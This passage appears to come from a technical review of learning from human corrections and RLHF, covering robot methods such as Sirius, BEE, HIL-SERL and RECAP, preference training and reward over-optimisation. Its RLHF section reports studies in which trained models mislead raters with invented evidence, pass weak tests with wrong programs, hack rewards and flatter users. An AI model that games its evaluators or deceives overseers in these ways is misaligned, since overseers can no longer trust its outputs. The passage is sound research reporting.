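loss = −Σ *w* log π(*a* | *s*), with *w* = (desired share of the data) / (actual share).

Human interventions get half of the total weight, whatever their share of the data, and the moments just before a takeover get none. The original demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other actions get the rest. In the plug attempt taken alone, the operator controls 20% of the steps, so each of those steps has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The robot's 65 uncorrected steps each have a weight of 0.5/0.65 = 0.77. The policy therefore copies the operator's recovery more strongly than the robot's own successful approach.

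Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two tasks with a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Each of the three rounds continued until the operator's interventions amounted to a third of the original demonstration data, so the total human input had doubled by the end. Without the operator's help, the policies' success rates were 8% higher than those of earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm, where each final test had 32 attempts. When the operator could intervene, every task succeeded from the start, and the operator's share of the work fell over the rounds.

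Performance peaked when interventions had half the weight. With less weight, the policy made too little use of them, and with more, its training data had too little variety. When the researchers limited the memory to 500 attempts, keeping those with the most interventions worked at least as well as keeping all the data, which in one task meant more than 3,000 attempts.

Both Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning assume that the robot was doing reasonably well whenever nobody stepped in. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, object that an action can be poor without prompting a takeover or making the attempt fail, and that copying it then reinforces a bad habit. Their method keeps the situations the robot met but replaces its old actions with those a later, better-trained policy would take, provided that successive versions of the policy agree. Because those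 versions may all share the same error, the new policy only has to come close to the replacement action, not match it exactly. In a tomato-picking task on a real robot, this method succeeded in 80% of attempts, against 40% for a method that learned from the corrections alone, given the same human feedback. In simulation, it also beat methods that copied the robot's old actions, which gives the objection some experimental support.

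### Takeovers as an uncertain constraint

Some parts of the operator's movements are also more informative than others. Someone guiding a plug may line it up sideways carefully but hold it at a different height each time. In a phone-charging task, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *BEE* that the spread of the operator's corrections differed about threefold among the arm's seven joints.

BEE starts with a trained model whose numbers stay fixed. At each takeover, it stores both the action this model proposed and the one the operator took. A second model learns to predict the operator's correction, along with how much it tends to vary in each dimension. A small extra policy then adjusts the fixed model's proposals. It learns by reinforcement learning, as in RECAP, the method that trained the laundry robot, and uses a running estimate of each action's value for completing the task. But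 it must stay within a limit on

deviation = average over dimensions of (policy's action − predicted human action)² / predicted variance.

Suppose the operator's placement of the plug varies over many takeovers by 0.5 mm sideways and 2 mm in height (standard deviations). A 1 mm sideways departure from the predicted correction then adds 1²/0.5² = 4 to the sum behind this average, while a 1 mm departure in height adds only 1²/2² = 0.25. The policy therefore has to follow the operator closely from side to side, but can experiment with the height to find what works best.

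Zhao and colleagues used three real tasks and one simulated task. They first trained π0.5 on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, then kept it fixed. Every method then had 90 more attempts on each real task and 45 in simulation. For BEE, about 20 of these were corrections collected in advance.

| Method | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
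| Starting model | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, from 60 attempts per task. For phone charging and cloth aligning, only the final precise phase counted.*

The comparison with RLT is more relevant here because DSRL takes no human corrections. RLT works with the same fixed model and records the operator's action as if the model had proposed it. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging, so BEE's advantage on that task was mainly that it learned faster. On snack hanging, a version of BEE that treated all dimensions alike did far worse than the full method, which supports the idea that differences between dimensions matter.

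When Zhao and colleagues tried DAgger on phone charging, the success rate fell from 90% to 63.3% because the policy copied an inconsistent operator. BEE sometimes needed a lot of help, with the operator in control for 65.3% of the steps during training on cloth aligning.

### Where corrections go wrong

**Late takeovers.** In the plug example, the operator reacted more slowly than Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius assume, so both methods count the first five steps of the drift as good behaviour. Liu and colleagues chose their window of 15 actions to match their operator's average reaction time of two seconds. Kelly and colleagues warn that human-gated DAgger is unsuitable where people cannot spot danger and react quickly.

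A late correction must also first undo the mistake, and a policy trained on many such corrections may start making recovery movements when nothing is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that draws the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds over the real workspace, so the operator could take over before the error. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many needless recovery movements as policies trained on late ones. With five correction episodes per condition, the new method also raised average success from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another, compared with human-gated DAgger. Timing does not explain all of that gain, because the method also trains the policy to prefer the operator's movement to the plan the operator rejected.

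Stepping in very early also has drawbacks. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how strict the expert was. A very strict expert kept the car out of situations it needed to learn from and had to supply more corrections, while a very lenient one taught it hardly anything. The best level of strictness was in between, but no real operator can set it precisely.

Full takeovers avoid the constant switching that makes drivers over-correct, but the handover can still be abrupt. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that insert parts precisely. According to the paper, a sudden takeover moves the robot into situations far from those its own policy produces, so the correction teaches less about the situations the robot would reach by itself. The paper proposes learning a small adjustment to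 add to the policy's action.

There is little evidence on how differences between operators affect learning from corrections. Liu and colleagues used a single operator for each task and caution that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. Zhao and colleagues leave multiple operators to future work. The closest test is a simulated race in which Spencer and colleagues used a neural network as the expert. The network judged similar-looking situations very differently, and both Expert Intervention Learning and human-gated DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Two people who disagree about when a plug is off course could plausibly have the same effect, because one would correct a movement that the other would let continue, which marks it as good enough.

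Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned in their last round of human-gated DAgger because the policy seldom needed help. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which applies a similar scheme to a clothes-folding robot, uses the falling intervention rate to judge when to stop collecting corrections. But the rate also falls if the operator becomes more lenient or stops paying attention.

The remaining failures also take longer to find. If an attempt takes ten seconds and one in ten fails, an operator sees a failure every 100 seconds on average. If one in a thousand fails, the average wait is nearly three hours, and the operator has to watch throughout. Sirius raises the weight of rare corrections to keep them influential, but this also magnifies the operator's mistakes. When interventions are 1% of the data, each intervention step has a weight of 50. Sparse corrections also make BEE's estimates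 of how much the operator varies less reliable.

Robots can instead ask for help, as some driverless cars do from remote staff. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which calls a person when the situation looks unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail. The force-aware method calls a person when the measured contact force differs from the predicted force, so one expert can supervise several robots. It might not call for help if a plug drifts without touching anything.

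## Training on human preferences

To correct a robot, a person has to be able to do the task. Judging is often easier, because people can recognise a good answer they could not have written themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a model. People compare the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, but it is now best known for helping to train chatbots.

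### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in what became the usual order of steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations, had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers, with no person involved.

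Each ranking yields pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rate players from the results of their matches, turns two scores into a probability:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If σ(*z*) stands for 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), then

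loss = −Σ log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

Suppose a user asks when a small bridge opened. One answer confidently gives the wrong year, while the other gives the right year but adds that it may be mistaken. If 73% of raters prefer the confident answer, the reward model's average loss is 0.69 when it scores the two answers equally, 0.58 when it scores the wrong answer 1 point higher, and 0.86 when it scores the wrong answer 3 points higher. The loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.73/0.27), or 0.99, so the model learns to score the wrong answer about 1 point higher. The calculation doesn't take into account which year is correct. It also produces the same gap whether the raters were all slightly unsure or split into two firm camps.

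### From a score to a policy

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the answers *y* that the policy generates, where π(*y*) is the policy's probability for an answer and π₀(*y*) is the starting model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. A larger β penalizes the policy more for moving away from the starting model.

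The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the two answers about the bridge, this means

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β).

| β | Wrong answer starts at 50% | Wrong answer starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Probability of the confident wrong answer under the best policy for the objective, if only two answers are possible and the reward gap is 1.*

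If 73% of raters prefer a wrong answer and the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, the optimal policy gives that answer almost every time, even if the starting model was right nine times in ten. Training in practice may stop well short of this optimum. When most raters prefer the right answer, the same effect can make the policy more dependable than any one rater.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy, so that an answer's reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves

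loss = −Σ log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Developers can minimise this loss by ordinary supervised learning on the pairs. For the bridge question, the loss is lowest at exactly the odds in the table, so DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the raters' preference for confident answers.

### What preference training improved

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which had the same 175 billion parameters, in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompts included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. These gains combine the effects of demonstrations and preferences, but InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons against a baseline trained on demonstrations alone.

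Ouyang and colleagues also counted invented facts in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias. It got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed ordinary text back into the training.

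This evidence is closer to real use than most laboratory results. The prompts came mainly from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, and the test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. But the customers who wrote the prompts didn't judge the answers. Contractors did, and the training was meant to raise rater approval. The lower rate of invented facts is therefore better evidence of reliability than the 85% preference rate.

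InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained little of either. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) studied distribution shift more systematically, in summarising and instruction-following. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, especially when the inputs differed a lot from the training data, but RLHF made the outputs much less varied.

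### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can fail because it predicts the raters' judgments badly, or because the raters are wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the first kind of failure. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model.

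At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score fell, although the imitation's score kept rising, which is called over-optimisation. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

- *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,
- *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one.

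The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83, in standard deviations above the starting policy. The score peaks at 1.0 with 148 answers and drops to 0.66 with 60,000, because with more answers to choose from, the winner is more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

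Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

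DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Adding a correction for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study gives no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Developers therefore cannot use that study to work out how many more comparisons to buy.

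In these experiments the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If it had been trained on the judgements of the raters in the bridge example, it would also score the wrong year higher. A policy that always gave the wrong year would then show no sign of over-optimisation.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the raters are wrong. They trained two small models, LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

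| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.*

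RLHF barely changed the share of correct outputs. Afterwards, the question-answering model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics, and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The programming reward was based on tests rather than human preferences. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less.

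Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the question-answering experiment. The code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When the three researchers gave both models the full text and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, accuracy with the general reward model rose from 49% to 72% during training. They saw no reward hacking, which they define as a rising score with falling accuracy.

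Missing text does not explain the whole difference. When the critics shortened the stories again while keeping Llama 3.1 and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not come back. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. That fairly describes many rating jobs, but the original paper never mentions the missing text and presents the set-up as standard practice.

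The critics did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, where the code also cut off about a third of the problems. The human results still show that people approved more wrong outputs from these two trained models, but these results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The 72% result does not show whether people would catch the newer model's remaining errors.

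### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Preference training can also damage calibration. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints its plots. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions matched how often those options were right, but afterwards they did not.

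In pretraining, a model that gives 95% probability to a continuation that appears 70% of the time has a higher loss than one that gives it 70%. Preference training doesn't correct overconfidence in this way. It multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward gap / β), which can raise an answer's probability from 70% to nearly 100% without making it right any more often.

Miscalibration is harmful when a model is highly confident in wrong answers, but some loss of calibration can be an improvement. A pretrained model that has never seen a person's birthday may spread its probability over every date in the year, and will then usually give a wrong date when asked. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that says "I don't know" instead is less well calibrated in this sense but makes fewer errors.

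Research from 2026 shows that the problem persisted after GPT-4. The review *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes part of the problem to chat-tuned models' overconfidence in answers they wrote themselves, and proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

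The GPT-4 plots measure confidence by the model's internal probabilities, while the age-guessing study uses the confidence that models express in words. The trend is also mixed, since the newer AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were better calibrated than the older ones.

Raters may also reward agreement and warmth. The calibration review links RLHF to sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's beliefs. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of this fault. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models on factual questions, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and training for warmth added 7.43 percentage points on average. The researchers trained for warmth deliberately, so the result shows how much errors would increase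 if raters rewarded warmth, but not how often raters do.

### Guessing instead of declining

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. It tested them on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, with 15 wordings for each task, and sorted the outputs into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant outputs include refusals and replies that don't answer the question.

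Models with instruction tuning or human feedback were right more often than raw models and less sensitive to wording. They also gave more wrong answers and avoided far fewer questions, with GPT-4 avoiding almost none. Avoidance rarely rose much with difficulty, and the models still failed some easy questions, so no range of difficulty was safe for users to rely on. People checking the outputs often accepted wrong answers as correct. Only easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are simple to check, came close to being safe.

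This comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the tuned BLOOM models had only supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, while the tuned LLaMA models had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Much of what counted as avoidance in the raw models was text that could not be read as an answer. Tuned models were more likely to explain that they did not know, but they still avoided answering less often overall. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning.

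Some newer models decline to answer much more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 33%.

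Not all later releases have continued in that direction. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 with 57% accuracy on a knowledge test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. But when it did not know the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species of microbe, using a prompt that let them answer "NA" for unknown species. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model, and was 2.5% for gpt-5 and 4% for grok-4. Models trained on human feedback can therefore learn to decline, at least when the prompt offers the option.

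### Are the raters to blame?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that much of the overconfidence comes from how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model always scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer. If it is 30% sure of an answer, for example, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit.

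They would state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. Guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

Errors also begin before any rater sees the model. The same researchers calculate that if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) list RLHF among the methods that reduce such errors. They also tested a safeguard that had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. It reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced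 right ones, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it.

Evidence from training without human raters independently supports the argument. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on maths problems that a program can mark. The models were already overconfident, with an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and the training made this worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared reward functions and found that models rewarded only for correct answers became the most overconfident, while those trained with rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence, were well calibrated.

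Fine-tuning a model for calibration before reinforcement learning can also help. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this step cut the average gap from 34 to 14 points on familiar kinds of problem and from 47 to 25 on unfamiliar ones. But on the unfamiliar problems, the fine-tuned model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong.

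These results show that models can become overconfident without human raters. They do not show how much of the overconfidence in models trained on human preferences comes from raters, which Kalai and colleagues do not measure. The two explanations overlap, because a rater who prefers a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one scores answers the same way the benchmarks do. Zhou and colleagues note that developers have usually penalised answers that hedge, so some of the raters' apparent preference for confident answers may come from the instructions they were given.

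Better instructions could therefore change the result without changing the algorithm. If raters of the bridge answers could look up the year and knew to penalise a wrong year heavily, 73% might prefer the correct but hedged answer. The reward gap would then be about 1 in that answer's favour instead, and the same training would push the model towards it. But raters can penalise only the errors they notice, and the people in the study by Wen and colleagues approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs even before RLHF.

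## Adding reinforcement learning to demonstrations and corrections

A chatbot's reward usually comes from a model of what raters like, but a robot's reward can often come from the result of its task, such as whether a memory card is in its slot. Reinforcement learning can use these results to improve a policy through practice. In the systems described here, that practice builds on human data.

Practice alone often fails because there is nothing to reward. If a task needs 20 correct choices in a row and an untrained robot gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until then, every attempt earns the same score. Demonstrations give the robot a policy that sometimes succeeds, so some attempts score better than others. Corrections get it past large mistakes that would take it a long time to escape by chance. Practice can then improve what people find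 hard to demonstrate, such as moving faster than the operator can.

### Driving with a penalty for crashes

Waymo, whose plain imitator had usually hit a parked car or got stuck behind it in 2018, later combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their policy maximises

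average total reward + λ × average log π(*a* | *s*),

where *a* is the human driver's action in situation *s* and λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward consists only of penalties. If the nearest vehicle is *d* metres away, the collision term is min(*d* − 1, 0), so a gap of 40 centimetres costs 0.6 and a gap of more than a metre costs nothing. A similar term applies near the edge of the road. The policy has to pick up everything else, including traffic lights and smooth steering, from the human driving.

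People also helped select the training data. A separate model, trained on about 86,000 human-labelled examples, predicted which driving segments would lead Waymo's own planner into a collision or near miss. Training on the hardest tenth of the segments, instead of all of them, cut plain imitation's failure rate in the hardest 1% of test scenarios from 9.7% to 5.8%.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
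|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

*Simulated results after training on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.*

The combined method had 38% fewer failures in the hardest scenarios than the better of the two imitation methods, but slightly more failures across all scenarios. It also travelled a shorter distance, so some of its advantage in the hardest scenarios may come from caution. In a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little effect on safety.

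Compared with reinforcement learning alone, which is the better test of what human input adds, including the human driving data halved failures across all scenarios and made the car less jerky. The test segments were separate from the training data, but the simulator replayed the recorded movements of other vehicles, which could not react to the car. In 15 of 40 failures of the combined method that Lu and colleagues examined, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from the recording, and some of those drivers would have braked on a real road.

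### Learning on a real robot arm

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms without a simulator. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses a classifier to recognise success from camera images. To train the classifier, an operator spends about five minutes steering the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. The robot then receives a reward whenever the classifier labels the task as finished. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

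The robot then practises while the operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse. HIL-SERL stores the robot's own steps in one memory and the demonstrations in another, and adds every takeover to both. Each training batch takes half its data from each memory, so at least half the batch is human data even after hours of practice.

Human-gated DAgger would simply copy the takeovers. HIL-SERL also estimates how good each action is. For every recorded step, training moves the action's estimated value towards

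reward + γ × estimated value of the next action,

where γ is slightly less than 1. The reward for finishing therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it. With γ = 0.99, success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 and success 100 steps away is worth 0.37, so faster routes score higher. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimated values, whether they came from the operator or the robot, so it can outgrow a clumsy correction.

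The estimates can also mislead if the operator helps too much. When the operator keeps succeeding from a given situation, it looks more promising than it is for the robot. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, particularly early in training. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and let the robot explore in between.

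| Task | Training time | Success: human-gated DAgger | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: DAgger → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 → 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 s |
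| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 s |

*Selected results, each from 100 attempts without human help.*

On these tasks, both methods had the same number of training attempts and roughly the same number of takeovers, so the difference comes mainly from how they used the data. Across all tasks, the imitation baselines had an average success rate of 49.7%, compared with 100% for HIL-SERL.

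Luo and colleagues also varied the human input while keeping reinforcement learning. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks they tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of memory-card insertions, none of the dashboard attempts and every attempt at flipping an object in a pan. The full system, which included corrections, reached 100% on all three tasks with about a tenth as many demonstrations. The robot therefore needed corrections to succeed reliably at the two precise assembly tasks, but not at the quick flip. This is some of the clearest evidence that more demonstrations cannot easily replace corrections.

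These results still come from laboratory tests of one narrow task at a time. A robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 attempts in a row, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate that would matter on an assembly line. The researchers also moved the motherboard during insertion and forced grippers open. The policies adjusted or grasped again, but the researchers report these tests as examples, without success rates.

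### How RECAP labels good and bad actions

HIL-SERL trains a small network for a short task. RECAP, which Physical Intelligence presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, applies reinforcement learning to a model with billions of parameters and to tasks with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. Many standard methods need the exact probability of a movement, which is hard to compute for this model because it builds each movement by refining random numbers. RECAP instead labels each action as good or bad and uses supervised learning.

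The labels start from the laundry robot's reward for success and speed. In the formula that Amin and colleagues give, each step receives

- *r* = 0 if the attempt ends there in success,
- *r* = −*C* if it ends there in failure, where *C* is a large constant,
- *r* = −1 at every other step.

A second, smaller model, the value function, learns from all the recorded attempts. It predicts the total reward still to come, which for an attempt that will succeed is roughly minus the number of steps left. RECAP rescales the values so that long and short tasks are comparable, but the values here are in plain steps, which are easier to follow.

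The advantage measures whether things went better or worse than the value function expected. During training on a particular task, RECAP calculates it over 50 steps:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value now.

Suppose the value function predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 400 more steps. If it predicts 330 more after the next 50, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If an arm has crumpled the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction is now 500, the advantage is −150. Calculating the advantage this way helps to find mistakes that cause trouble only later. When making espresso, the robot may pick up the portafilter, the handled basket for the ground coffee, at a bad angle and then fail to lock it into the machine. If earlier attempts with that grip went badly, the predicted value should fall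 as soon as the robot grasps the portafilter.

RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a cut-off and "negative" otherwise. In an earlier preprint, Amin and colleagues say that they usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the robot's own data was positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded successfully but slowly, they labelled only about 10% positive. The policy receives the label as a few words of text alongside the instruction. It trains on both positive and negative actions, but when the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label.

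Asking for a positive action changes the robot's behaviour in proportion to what the data contains:

new probability = old probability × P(positive | action) / P(positive).

Suppose a robot grasps a collar from the left 70% of the time and from the right 30%. Left grasps are labeled positive 20% of the time and right grasps 80%, so 38% of all grasps are positive. Conditioning on the positive label raises the chance of grasping from the right from 30% to 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.38 = 63%. A third grasp that the robot never tries still has a probability of zero in this calculation, but a human correction can add that grasp to the data.

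RECAP labels every human correction positive, whatever its advantage. Otherwise, if an operator spent 100 steps freeing a tangled sleeve, the correction could be labeled negative because it was slow, and the policy would learn to avoid it. Like DAgger, RECAP assumes that the expert is right, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. A clumsy correction gets the same label as a good one, whereas BEE can use its value estimate to depart from the operator's actions where corrections vary. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan uses a method that pairs each correction, as a positive example, with the robot actions it replaced, as negative examples.

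The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Train the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive.
3. Run the robot on that task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert ready to take over, and mark each attempt a success or a failure.
4. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task and calculate new labels.
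5. Retrain the policy with those labels, and return to step 3.

Each round retrains both models from their step 1 versions, which prevents them from drifting as rounds accumulate. One round of retraining takes about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor and is often enough for a large improvement. Unlike HIL-SERL, RECAP does not update the policy while the robot is collecting data.

### What RECAP's results show about human input

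| Task | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None | 50% more folds per hour after two rounds |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than twice as many folds per hour, about half the failures |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | More than twice as many drinks per hour, about half the failures |
| Boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round | Folding and labelling each succeed about 90% of the time after two rounds |

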